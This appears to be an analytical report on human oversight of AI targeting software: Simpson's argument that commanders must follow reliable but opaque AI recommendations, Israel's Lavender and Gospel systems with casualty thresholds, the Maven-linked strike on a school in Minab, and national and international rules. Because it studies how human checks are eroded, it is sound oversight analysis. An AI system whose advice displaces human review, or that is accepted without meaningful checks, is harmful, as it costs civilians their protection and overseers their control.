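In the easier West Point rounds, a careful cadet could compare the wings with the guide and see that the AI was wrong. Commanders will often have no such guide. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Thomas Simpson considers a recommendation that looks like a mistake but is better than anything the commander would have thought of.

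His title refers to a 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where expert commentators thought no strong player would. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play there about once in 10,000 times. The move proved decisive. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and thinks much of the military value of decision-support systems will come from it, since an enemy cannot easily prepare for a plan that no human would make.

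Simpson's military example is a system that recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot, because enemy soldiers can easily attack a tank at close range among buildings. The system may have calculated that there are hardly any enemy infantry nearby and that only a tank can reach the far side of town before the enemy finishes fortifying a bridge. The commander may see none of this. He cannot use military doctrine to check the plan, because the plan contradicts it, so he can judge the advice only by the system's general reliability. If he follows the advice and wins, he will never know whether his own plan would have worked as well.

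Simpson therefore concludes that if a commander uses an approved system as instructed and the plan fails, the blame should fall mainly on the people and institutions that approved and regulate the system, and possibly on nobody. The commander should get no praise for success either. Simpson also argues that a commander has a duty to comply when the armed force knows that the system does better at achieving the objective and protecting soldiers and civilians. A patient may refuse a treatment he does not understand because he risks only his own health, but a commander who refuses a better plan because nobody can explain it risks the lives of soldiers who have to obey him.

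If Simpson is right, a commander's override has almost no role in such a case. The important check happens months earlier, when officials who know nothing about this town or this bridge test and approve the system. The tank crew may well object, but if they only repeat that tanks are vulnerable in towns, they tell the commander nothing new. If the commander refers the question to a superior officer, that officer will be just as puzzled unless he has other information.

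It is harder to know that a system does better in war than in Go. AlphaGo's successor trained on 4.9 million games against itself, under fixed rules and with a clear winner each time. There are few wars to learn from, and enemies change their methods. Simpson accepts that training with a system cannot remove the need for trust, because an exercise does not include the real enemy.

A good overall record can also hide poor performance on the recommendations that are in doubt. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations. Experienced staff find 900 of them sensible, and 95% of those are right. The other 100 look absurd, and 40% of those are right. The system is right almost 90% of the time overall, but a commander who follows an absurd-looking recommendation will be wrong more often than not. A broken system and a brilliant one can both produce plans that look like mistakes,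 so testers would need a separate record for the surprising recommendations before a duty to comply made sense. That record would take a long time to build because such recommendations are rare.

Simpson's argument is stronger for systems that have such a record, and it puts the burden on the right people when a commander has no means of judging a plan. But commanders will seldom be in that position. Even a baffling plan can depend on a few ordinary facts, and the armed force can require its supplier to display them. The officer may be unable to tell whether sending the tank is brilliant, but if the screen shows that the plan depends on there being no enemy infantry along the route, he can send a drone to look.

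## Approval levels in Israeli targeting in Gaza

An armed force can decide in advance which strikes a commander may approve alone and which he must refer to someone more senior. For example, he may have to refer any strike that staff estimate will kill more than a set number of civilians. At the start of the war in Gaza in October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly raised this number while also using software that proposed targets far faster than analysts could. Most early coverage was about the software rather than the number that determined which strikes went to a senior officer.

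### How the number works

In an invented example, staff propose 100 strikes. They expect no civilian deaths from 30 of them, one to five from each of another 30, six to twenty from each of 32, and more than twenty from each of the remaining eight.

| Most civilian deaths a lower commander may accept | Strikes he can approve alone | Strikes he must refer upwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 |
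| 20 | 92 | 8 |

Raising the limit from zero to 20 deaths removes 62 strikes from senior review, even though the software, targets and estimates stay the same. Lowering the rank that may approve strikes has a similar effect. If the military lets a lieutenant colonel accept up to 20 deaths when previously only a general could, the general no longer reviews those strikes, even though the limit is still 20.

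A limit above zero is meant to save senior officers' time for the hardest cases. If the limit were zero and software proposed ten times as many strikes, the general in the example would receive 700 referrals instead of 70. He would have to find more reviewers, examine each case less carefully or raise the limit. Faster target production can therefore lead to a higher limit even if nobody has decided to accept more civilian deaths per strike.

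Escalation also depends on the estimate of how many civilians are present. If the limit is 20 and staff think 12 civilians are in a building that actually holds 30, they will not refer the strike for higher approval.

The limit also does not settle whether a strike is lawful. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, which depends on the target. Killing four civilians to hit a minor target could be excessive even when the limit is 20. If officers treat every strike below the limit as approved, they are using a rule about when to escalate a decision as permission to strike.

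### The limits after 7 October

The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the attackers took more than 250 hostages. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military changed its rules of engagement the same day, at 1 p.m. according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the main finding, which was that mid-ranking officers could now order attacks on many kinds of military target even if as many as 20 civilians might die.

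Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods remained lawful. The rule change is therefore the best-supported part of the story. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* adds that the investigation found contested methods of estimating the risk to civilians, and strikes based on less intelligence than in earlier conflicts. Either would have weakened the limit further, because staff can apply it only to what they know.

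Eight months earlier, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) had reported similar numbers. The magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Two said that in the first weeks of the war officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant, whereas the military had previously accepted none when it assassinated low-ranking militants. One officer, "A.", said this required no special permission.

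Another source, "B.", gave the clearest evidence that the limit on civilian deaths affected which strikes went ahead. He said that the limit fell from 15 to five after about a week, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The military later raised the limit again. If B. is right, the lower limit protected some families even though the software was still proposing the same kinds of target.

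General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, described a much stricter limit on expected civilian deaths in an interview that +972 cites. The limit was typically zero for a low-level commander, and Gersten needed special permission from the four-star general who headed US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. By A.'s account, officers in an Israeli target room would have made that decision themselves.

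Referral to a higher level did not guarantee restraint, however. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that commanders needed higher approval to exceed the preset number of civilian casualties for a valuable target. According to +972's sources, the army several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to reach one senior Hamas commander. In those cases, someone more senior gave the approval.

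### What the software recommends

The Israeli air force used to run out of known targets after a few weeks of fighting, so the government announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a "bank" of targets in advance, as RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* explains. According to Sylvia (2025), a related tool, Fire Factory, was first used in combat in 2021, when it analysed large amounts of data to speed up the planning of air strikes in Gaza.

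Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures that it associates with militants. According to Ynet's summary of a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, the Israeli military used Gospel to quickly produce hundreds of new targets when its target bank began to run low after October 2023. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, along with critics' objection that the system was unproven.

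Lavender recommends people as potential targets. According to +972's sources, it learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Four of the sources said the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

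People can also change the score threshold for an attack without changing the software. B. said that on days without enough targets, his unit attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors shouted for more of them. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people who had been marked and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. One source said that he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank.

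### Two accounts of the check

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this description. In its reply to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its findings, the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. The IDF says that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that commanders then assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. In a longer explanation published that June, the IDF (2024) also describes Gospel and its other data tools as support for intelligence analysts.

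According to +972, the army spent much less time examining suspected junior militants. It first had people check a random sample of several hundred Lavender targets and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, it allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. Several sources said the only remaining check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he did this by listening to a voice recording for about 20 seconds, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

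The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military mostly describes its directives and the officers describe what they did. A directive can require an independent examination while a unit short of time reduces it to one question. On other points, the accounts contradict each other. The IDF says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. But +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the military had used it in 2021. The denial is hard to reconcile with that lecture, unless the military had stopped using the system or does not count ranking people for analysts as prediction.

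The anonymous testimony has weaknesses too. The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, although others described the same check. The sources also disagree about timing. One, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, but others said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks. If E. is right, much of that bombing came before the 20-second check became routine. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts, and David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) against quick conclusions while the military gave no independent access to its systems.

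Analysts vetted Gospel's proposals before they entered the target bank, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of Washington Post reporting, which drew partly on people familiar with the intelligence work. This supports the military's claim that a person reviewed the software's proposals before a strike. The account does not establish how long analysts spent on each proposal. Logs showing when an analyst opened the underlying intelligence would be much better evidence than either side has published.

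### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

The time an analyst has for each target limits what the analyst can find out about it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. His figures are for Gospel, while the 20-second figure is for Lavender, so the table combines them only for illustration. The last column is an estimate of what a competent analyst could do.

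| Time per target | Total for 100 targets | Total for 37,000 targets | What the analyst could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 206 hours | One simple fact, such as whether a voice is male |
| 2 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1,233 hours | Name, age and address against a register |
| 20 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | Who has been using the phone, and whether a second source supports the identification |

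The check for a male voice could catch only a woman marked by mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. In those cases the officer would hear a male voice and miss the mistake. If one in ten of the system's errors were a woman and the officer always noticed, the check would lower an error rate of 10% to 9%, according to the reviewer formula from the start of the report. With twenty minutes, the officer might be able to notice that the voice on the phone had changed in the past week.

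Longer checks would have required more staff, but they were possible. At 20 minutes each, checking 100 targets a day would occupy between four and five analysts on eight-hour shifts. By mid-December 2023, OPB reported, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, or a little over 300 a day. Checking all of those for 20 minutes each would have taken about 14 analysts. The total resources needed would be greater, because translators, drones and lawyers are also scarce, and before the war a full investigation of a single target was a long process. By his own account, B. checked "dozens" of targets a day. Even 60 checks of 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes, so his other duties or the demand for targets, rather than the length of the day, must have kept the checks short.

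Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that the scarcity of time in Gaza was "induced" by superiors, who expected people to keep pace with the software and judged them by how many targets they produced. In a nuclear attack, by contrast, less than half an hour passes between launch and impact, and the defenders cannot change that. The paper's account of Gaza relies on +972's reporting, so it explains that testimony but does not corroborate it. The distinction is still useful because commanders can lower a quota that leaves too little time, whereas automation may be the remedy when an enemy missile causes the shortage.

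### What the 90% figure covers

A possible defense of the short check is that the army had already tested the system. This resembles Simpson's argument that the important decision is whether to approve a system, and that officers should follow it once it is approved. One source, B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another source thought it a waste to spend an officer's time on a junior militant.

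A sample of several hundred gives a reasonable estimate of the error rate. With 300 names and 10% errors, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. But the estimate applies only to the settings tested. If officers lower the score at which a person becomes a target, they add people whose classification is less certain, and the error rate will probably rise. B. described frequent changes of this kind, and no one who testified mentioned a new sample after each one.

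The sample also measured links to Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civilian ministry employee as a correct identification. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (September 2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

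The military could have corrected the original 90% estimate if it had recorded whom later strikes killed. RUSI found no sign that the military was feeding such information back into its systems, and cites +972's claim that the military had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, it would keep relying on the same estimate however much conditions had changed.

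### Who objected, and to whom

There is little evidence of objections inside the Israeli chain of command. The most direct comes from Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, who says in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets proposed by the software. His account makes it less likely that reviewers approved every target, but without the number of rejections, it is impossible to tell whether review caught many errors or few.

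Some proposed strikes in +972's account also failed the test for civilian harm. "C.", an officer who used several of the automated programs, said that when this happened nobody minded, because thousands of other targets were waiting. Rejections therefore may not have reduced the total number of strikes.

Lawyers may have had more influence over the general rules than over individual strikes. RUSI doubts that a military lawyer rigorously examined every attack, given the number of attacks, and suggests that legal advice may have consisted only of checking whether the predicted deaths fell within the accepted range. A. said that the army's international law department had never before given "sweeping approval" to such a high limit. An objection to the limit could have affected hundreds of strikes. Once the department had accepted it, a lawyer who considered a particular strike disproportionate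 would have had to argue against their own department's number.

Senior officers disagreed about the quality of the intelligence the new methods produced, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post investigation. Ynet's summary mentions concern that reliance on AI had weakened human intelligence work. Neither summary describes a case in which an analyst's complaint led the military to change a limit.

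Officers also had reasons to keep quiet. Amoroso and colleagues point out that people who override a system can expect to be blamed if they are wrong, but can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation. The source who was troubled by Lavender's training data does not say in the article whether he told his superiors. B. eventually told journalists about his doubts, partly because he thought the policy would help Hamas recruit and would make Israelis less safe.

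The mass targeting of junior militants in their homes ended, but the sources attributed this to other causes. Some mentioned American pressure, and E. said that the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The software that linked people to houses had also become less useful because most homes were damaged and most of the population had been displaced.

### How much the software explains

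The first reports led many commentators to describe machines that killed with hardly any human involvement. Later writers, and some of the original reporters, put more weight on human decisions. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes experts who attribute the killing to deliberate choices by Israel's leaders. Noah Sylvia, who wrote both RUSI commentaries, concludes that the military used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it, and that only people are to blame for failures. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* takes a middle position, arguing that AI is "not the sole cause" of civilian deaths but made it possible to find targets at unprecedented speed.

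A rough calculation supports the emphasis on the rules. A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, and in ten of them the supposed militant is a civilian. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Of those civilians, 110 die in the ten strikes based on mistaken identifications, and 900 die in strikes on correctly identified militants. Perfect software would prevent about one in nine of the civilian deaths, while a limit of five civilian deaths per strike would send all 100 strikes to a higher commander or stop them.

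The example assumes that the number of strikes stays the same, but the software's largest contribution was to supply more targets. An army that can find only 50 targets a year can't bomb 100 homes in a day, whatever its rules allow. Brianna Rosen told Responsible Statecraft that permissive rules and the system's errors add to each other. The high limit let officers approve strikes alone, and the software supplied enough names for them to keep doing so.

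How much Gospel and Lavender each contributed in practice is still unknown. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that outsiders without privileged access can rarely establish what role such software played in a particular use of force. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, by the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count does not show which of those strikes began with a recommendation from either system.

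A limit on each strike also does not limit the total number of deaths. Officers could approve 100 attacks in a day, each expected to kill 15 civilians, and so accept 1,500 expected civilian deaths without referring any decision to a superior. An armed force could add a limit on total expected deaths per day or week and require a senior commander's approval for further strikes once that limit was reached. The commander might still approve them, but would have to do so knowing the total.

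## Maven in the Iran war and the rules on human judgement

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Targeting staff had run the site through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and no later human review stopped the strike. Years earlier, an American analyst had recorded that the site was changing, but in a computer system that was not linked to the main targeting database.

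The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October. Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the inquiry and to more than two dozen other people, all of whom asked for anonymity. Such officials may prefer to blame staff cuts or a contractor, and outsiders cannot check their account against the report. Part of their account is easy to confirm because commercial satellite images show the changes at the site.

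### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, combines over 150 data inputs into one picture, and staff use it to choose targets and direct the operations against them. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American attack on Iran, has Palantir employees with security clearances in its headquarters to keep the software working.

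Before the attack, staff entered possible targets into Maven, each with its classification from the intelligence records. They used the software to assess how well the targets fitted the aims of the operation and to produce a list of recommended targets for the first day. People approve targets after this step, through the usual review by analysts, lawyers and a commander.

Preparing such a list used to take staff hours. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The slower process probably served as an occasional safety check, though nobody had designed it as one. An officer who has to write down why a compound matters to the enemy's navy will look at the compound, and may question why it has a football pitch.

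### Did Maven nominate the school?

Maven recommended the site from among many potential targets, but it did not discover the site or decide that it was military. American records had listed it for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

The published account leaves open how much of the recommendation came from the software's calculations and how much from the priorities that staff had set. Centcom had put the Guard's naval division high on its list of targets. The mistake was in the record before any software ranked it, so an officer sorting the same records by hand, with the same priorities, might well have picked the same site.

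Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing in the officials' account contradicts this if fault means a malfunction. But the officials said some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though they did not know why those personnel expected this. People familiar with the contracts said that the government was responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

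Staff made an error of commission by accepting a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. Skitka's students made the second error too, but their aid was supposed to give warnings. Some of the Centcom staff were waiting for a warning that the software's maker says it never promised to provide.

### How an old label survived

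The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 the analyst logged the changes, but the main database kept the old label.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image seven years old in February 2026 would date from early 2019, after the walls had gone up and the playground had been marked. Either the images were older than that, or they lacked the detail to show a playground, or they showed one and nobody recognised it. Requiring a recent image of every target would address the first possibility and perhaps the second, but not the third.

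| Person or check | What could have revealed the school | Why the strike went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Visible changes to the site | The note went into a system that did not feed the main database |
| Keepers of the database | Almost a decade of visible construction | They left the Revolutionary Guard label in place |
| Imagery specialists | A recent, detailed satellite image | Officials reportedly relied on old images |
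| Maven | A conflict between the label and other data | Palantir added a function to look for such conflicts only after the strike |
| Civilian-harm team | A map of civilian life around the base | Nobody involved the team |
| Lawyers and commander | A correct target file | The file presumably described a military site |
| Launch crew | A view of the target | A Tomahawk crew normally works from coordinates, far away |

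The last two rows are inferences from how such strikes usually work. If they are right, the people with the clearest power to halt the attack had the least chance of seeing a reason to stop it.

Adding reviewers at the end would have helped very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the files on mistaken targets contain a clue to the mistake, and that a reviewer notices the clue half the time. One reviewer catches 10% of the mistakes, and three working independently catch 17.5%. If the armed force instead connects its databases, so that 60% of the files on mistaken targets contain a clue, a single reviewer catches 30%.

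The 2019 note was therefore probably the best chance to save the school, since someone had already looked at the site. Officials describe it as a remark about modifications, and it may not have included the word "school". But a rule could have blocked strikes on any target with an unresolved note until someone had looked at the site again. If 100 of 1,000 targets had such notes and each took 20 minutes to resolve, four analysts could finish in just over one working day.

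Such a rule has drawbacks. Most of the 100 notes would turn out to be harmless, and an enemy who learned of the rule could paint a playground on a barracks to delay a strike. Delaying a strike on a building by a day also matters more in a surprise attack, because a naval headquarters that survives the first day can order ships to sea. Still, the planners could have struck the other 900 targets on time and left the doubtful ones for the second day.

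### The teams that nobody asked

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. The Biden administration responded by building up teams in the Pentagon and its commands to prevent civilian harm. The teams mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who might be there, and suggested less dangerous ways to carry out a strike.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of this. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on any team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning.

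American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours, which is a little over four working days for ten people or about 42 for one person. The White House demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, so even the old team would have struggled to check everything after that. But the Minab site had been on file for years, and the team could have reviewed files like it before anyone ordered an attack.

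Officials say it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. A school operating openly beside a base on a list of likely targets seems close to the easiest thing such a team could find. The team could still have accepted the label, or a planner in a hurry could have ignored its doubts, since the reviews were routine but not mandatory. They also disappeared easily because, with no rule requiring them, a command could stop doing them without anyone's permission.

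Congress has so far concentrated on obtaining the facts. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its report on the Iran school strike to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report in July, said the Pentagon had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. That review would be the natural place to explain why nobody corrected the label.

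A United Nations fact-finding mission has issued the harshest official judgement so far. It concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Still, it is hard to argue that a check was not feasible when one of the armed forces' own analysts had already recorded the changes.

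### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known American rule on human judgement is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

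Developers must therefore test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or prompt for further input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need that review because a person chooses the target.

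The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes how American diplomats have defended this flexibility against fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. The level of human judgement appropriate for a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles would be far too low for a strike on a town.

None of this usefully applied to Maven. The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and Maven does not launch anything. The Tomahawks flew to coordinates that people had approved, which meets the directive's requirement for human selection. The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to use software that cues and prioritises targets, as long as the operator keeps the decision to select them. Its test is whether a human selected the school, and it does not cover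 how that person came to believe the school was a naval base.

Critics of decision-support systems regard this as the more important question. Human Rights Watch argues that such software can degrade the judgement on which legal compliance depends, and warns that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that oversight in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran satisfies the requirement for a human in the loop in name, while incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it.

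One argument for leaving the directive as it is concerns the burden of extending it. Software for maps, logistics and weather can all affect a strike, and a senior review of every such program would take years. The law of war and the Pentagon's general principles for AI also apply to Maven already. An extension limited to software that recommends specific targets would avoid most of the burden, and could require the maker to state which checks the software does not perform. At Centcom, such a statement might have corrected the staff who thought Maven checked for outdated intelligence.

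The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, treats that version as the one in force. The directive is departmental policy, so the department can rewrite it. A Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would write rules on the subject into law.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's equivalent, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024 and uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". It is broader than the American directive because it covers AI across defence, including decision-support software. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. An analyst who suspects that a system keeps mislabelling buildings can report this to these officers, but they deal with risks over the system's life, and the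 publication does not give the analyst the power to delay an imminent strike.

NATO's AI strategy lists governability among its principles of responsible use. Under this principle, AI applications should allow for appropriate interaction between people and machines, the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy does not specify who takes those steps. The principle might not have applied at Minab, where Maven seems to have behaved as its makers intended, because the power to switch off a malfunctioning system is of little use when the system works but the record is wrong.

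The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a subordinate a power of override. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The overseers, who need not be the most senior people involved, must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

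The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so these rules do not bind an army's targeting staff. A member state could still copy the article into its military rules. The override provision would have done the least to protect the school in Minab, because nobody had a reason to use it. The duty to make overseers understand the system's limits would have done more. Requiring two separate confirmations might have helped if the second person had used different data, though Cymek's experiments suggest that both people might have checked less carefully.

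### The outcome in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary devices. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

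Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

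The expert group's earlier drafts give some idea of what the instrument may contain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would have states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures include limits on where and how long a weapon operates, a means of deactivating it in time, and steps to reduce automation bias. It also calls for internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, which would provide a kind of escalation channel, but only after the attack.

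The draft has no clause that lets a subordinate stop or refer a decision. It also covers only autonomous weapons, which excludes Maven and all other decision-support systems.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. By then the wording had changed to "control and human judgment". Greece told the group that it preferred the original wording but could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another UN transcript. In a third transcript, Turkey stated that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. States that read the phrase so differently will have trouble agreeing on specifics such as who may halt a strike.

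| Rule | Does it reach software like Maven? | Can anyone below the commander stop or refer a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | Operators can switch weapon functions off, but have no right to refer a target |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes | Staff can raise a system's risks, but have no special power over a single strike |
| NATO's governability principle | Yes | It provides for deactivation, but does not name who may order it |
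| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not when the use is exclusively military | Yes in civilian use, for the people assigned to oversee the system |
| Draft elements for the conventional weapons convention | No, only autonomous weapons | No |

Other law fills part of the gap by requiring an attack to stop once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, whatever these documents say. But this duty depends on somebody noticing that the target is civilian, and in Minab the analyst who noticed had no part in the attack.

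### A late override or a better design

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One response is to stop relying on final approval as the main safeguard and build human judgement into the system's design. Designers and the officers who instruct them would decide in advance which data a recommendation must rest on, what disqualifies a target, and when the software must stop and wait for a person.

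Minab is good evidence for this view. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner, and newer versions can change target in flight, so there was probably time to divert the missiles after launch. But the people involved believed they were attacking a naval base, so they had no reason to divert them. A system that added the analyst's note to the target file would have given every later reviewer a reason to hesitate, both in January and on the day of the strike.

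But designers cannot foresee every target. Maven drew on more than 150 inputs, and the remark that mattered was apparently in none of them. After the strike, Palantir built functions that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible fix for that failure, but it cannot catch facts that no database contains. For example, families may move into an empty depot the night before an attack. Only someone watching a live feed could notice them, and that person would still need to be able to call off the attack.

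The two safeguards therefore suit different facts. A system can establish whether a building is a school before anyone plans a strike, because that changes over months or years, but whether children are in the yard can change within a minute. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* describes a German position on autonomous weapons that includes both safeguards, as "control in design and control in use". The same division would work for software that recommends targets.

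Design also shifts power to people the commander may never meet. An engineer who decides that a note older than five years no longer counts has made a judgement about which buildings are safe to bomb, possibly without realising it. Suppliers also have views about what their products should do, which was partly the cause of the contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over its model, Claude. An officer will find it much harder to change a default setting during a war than to argue with a lawyer down the corridor about one target.

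Judgement made earlier in the process need not be automated. In Minab the earliest warning came from a person looking at pictures, and the system failed by losing what that person wrote. A better design could attach such a doubt to the target file and block the strike until a named officer had answered it. The analyst's remark would then trigger a form of approval before action, without giving the analyst a permanent veto. Officers in a hurry might dismiss doubts with a click, so the system would also need to record what they had looked at before doing so.

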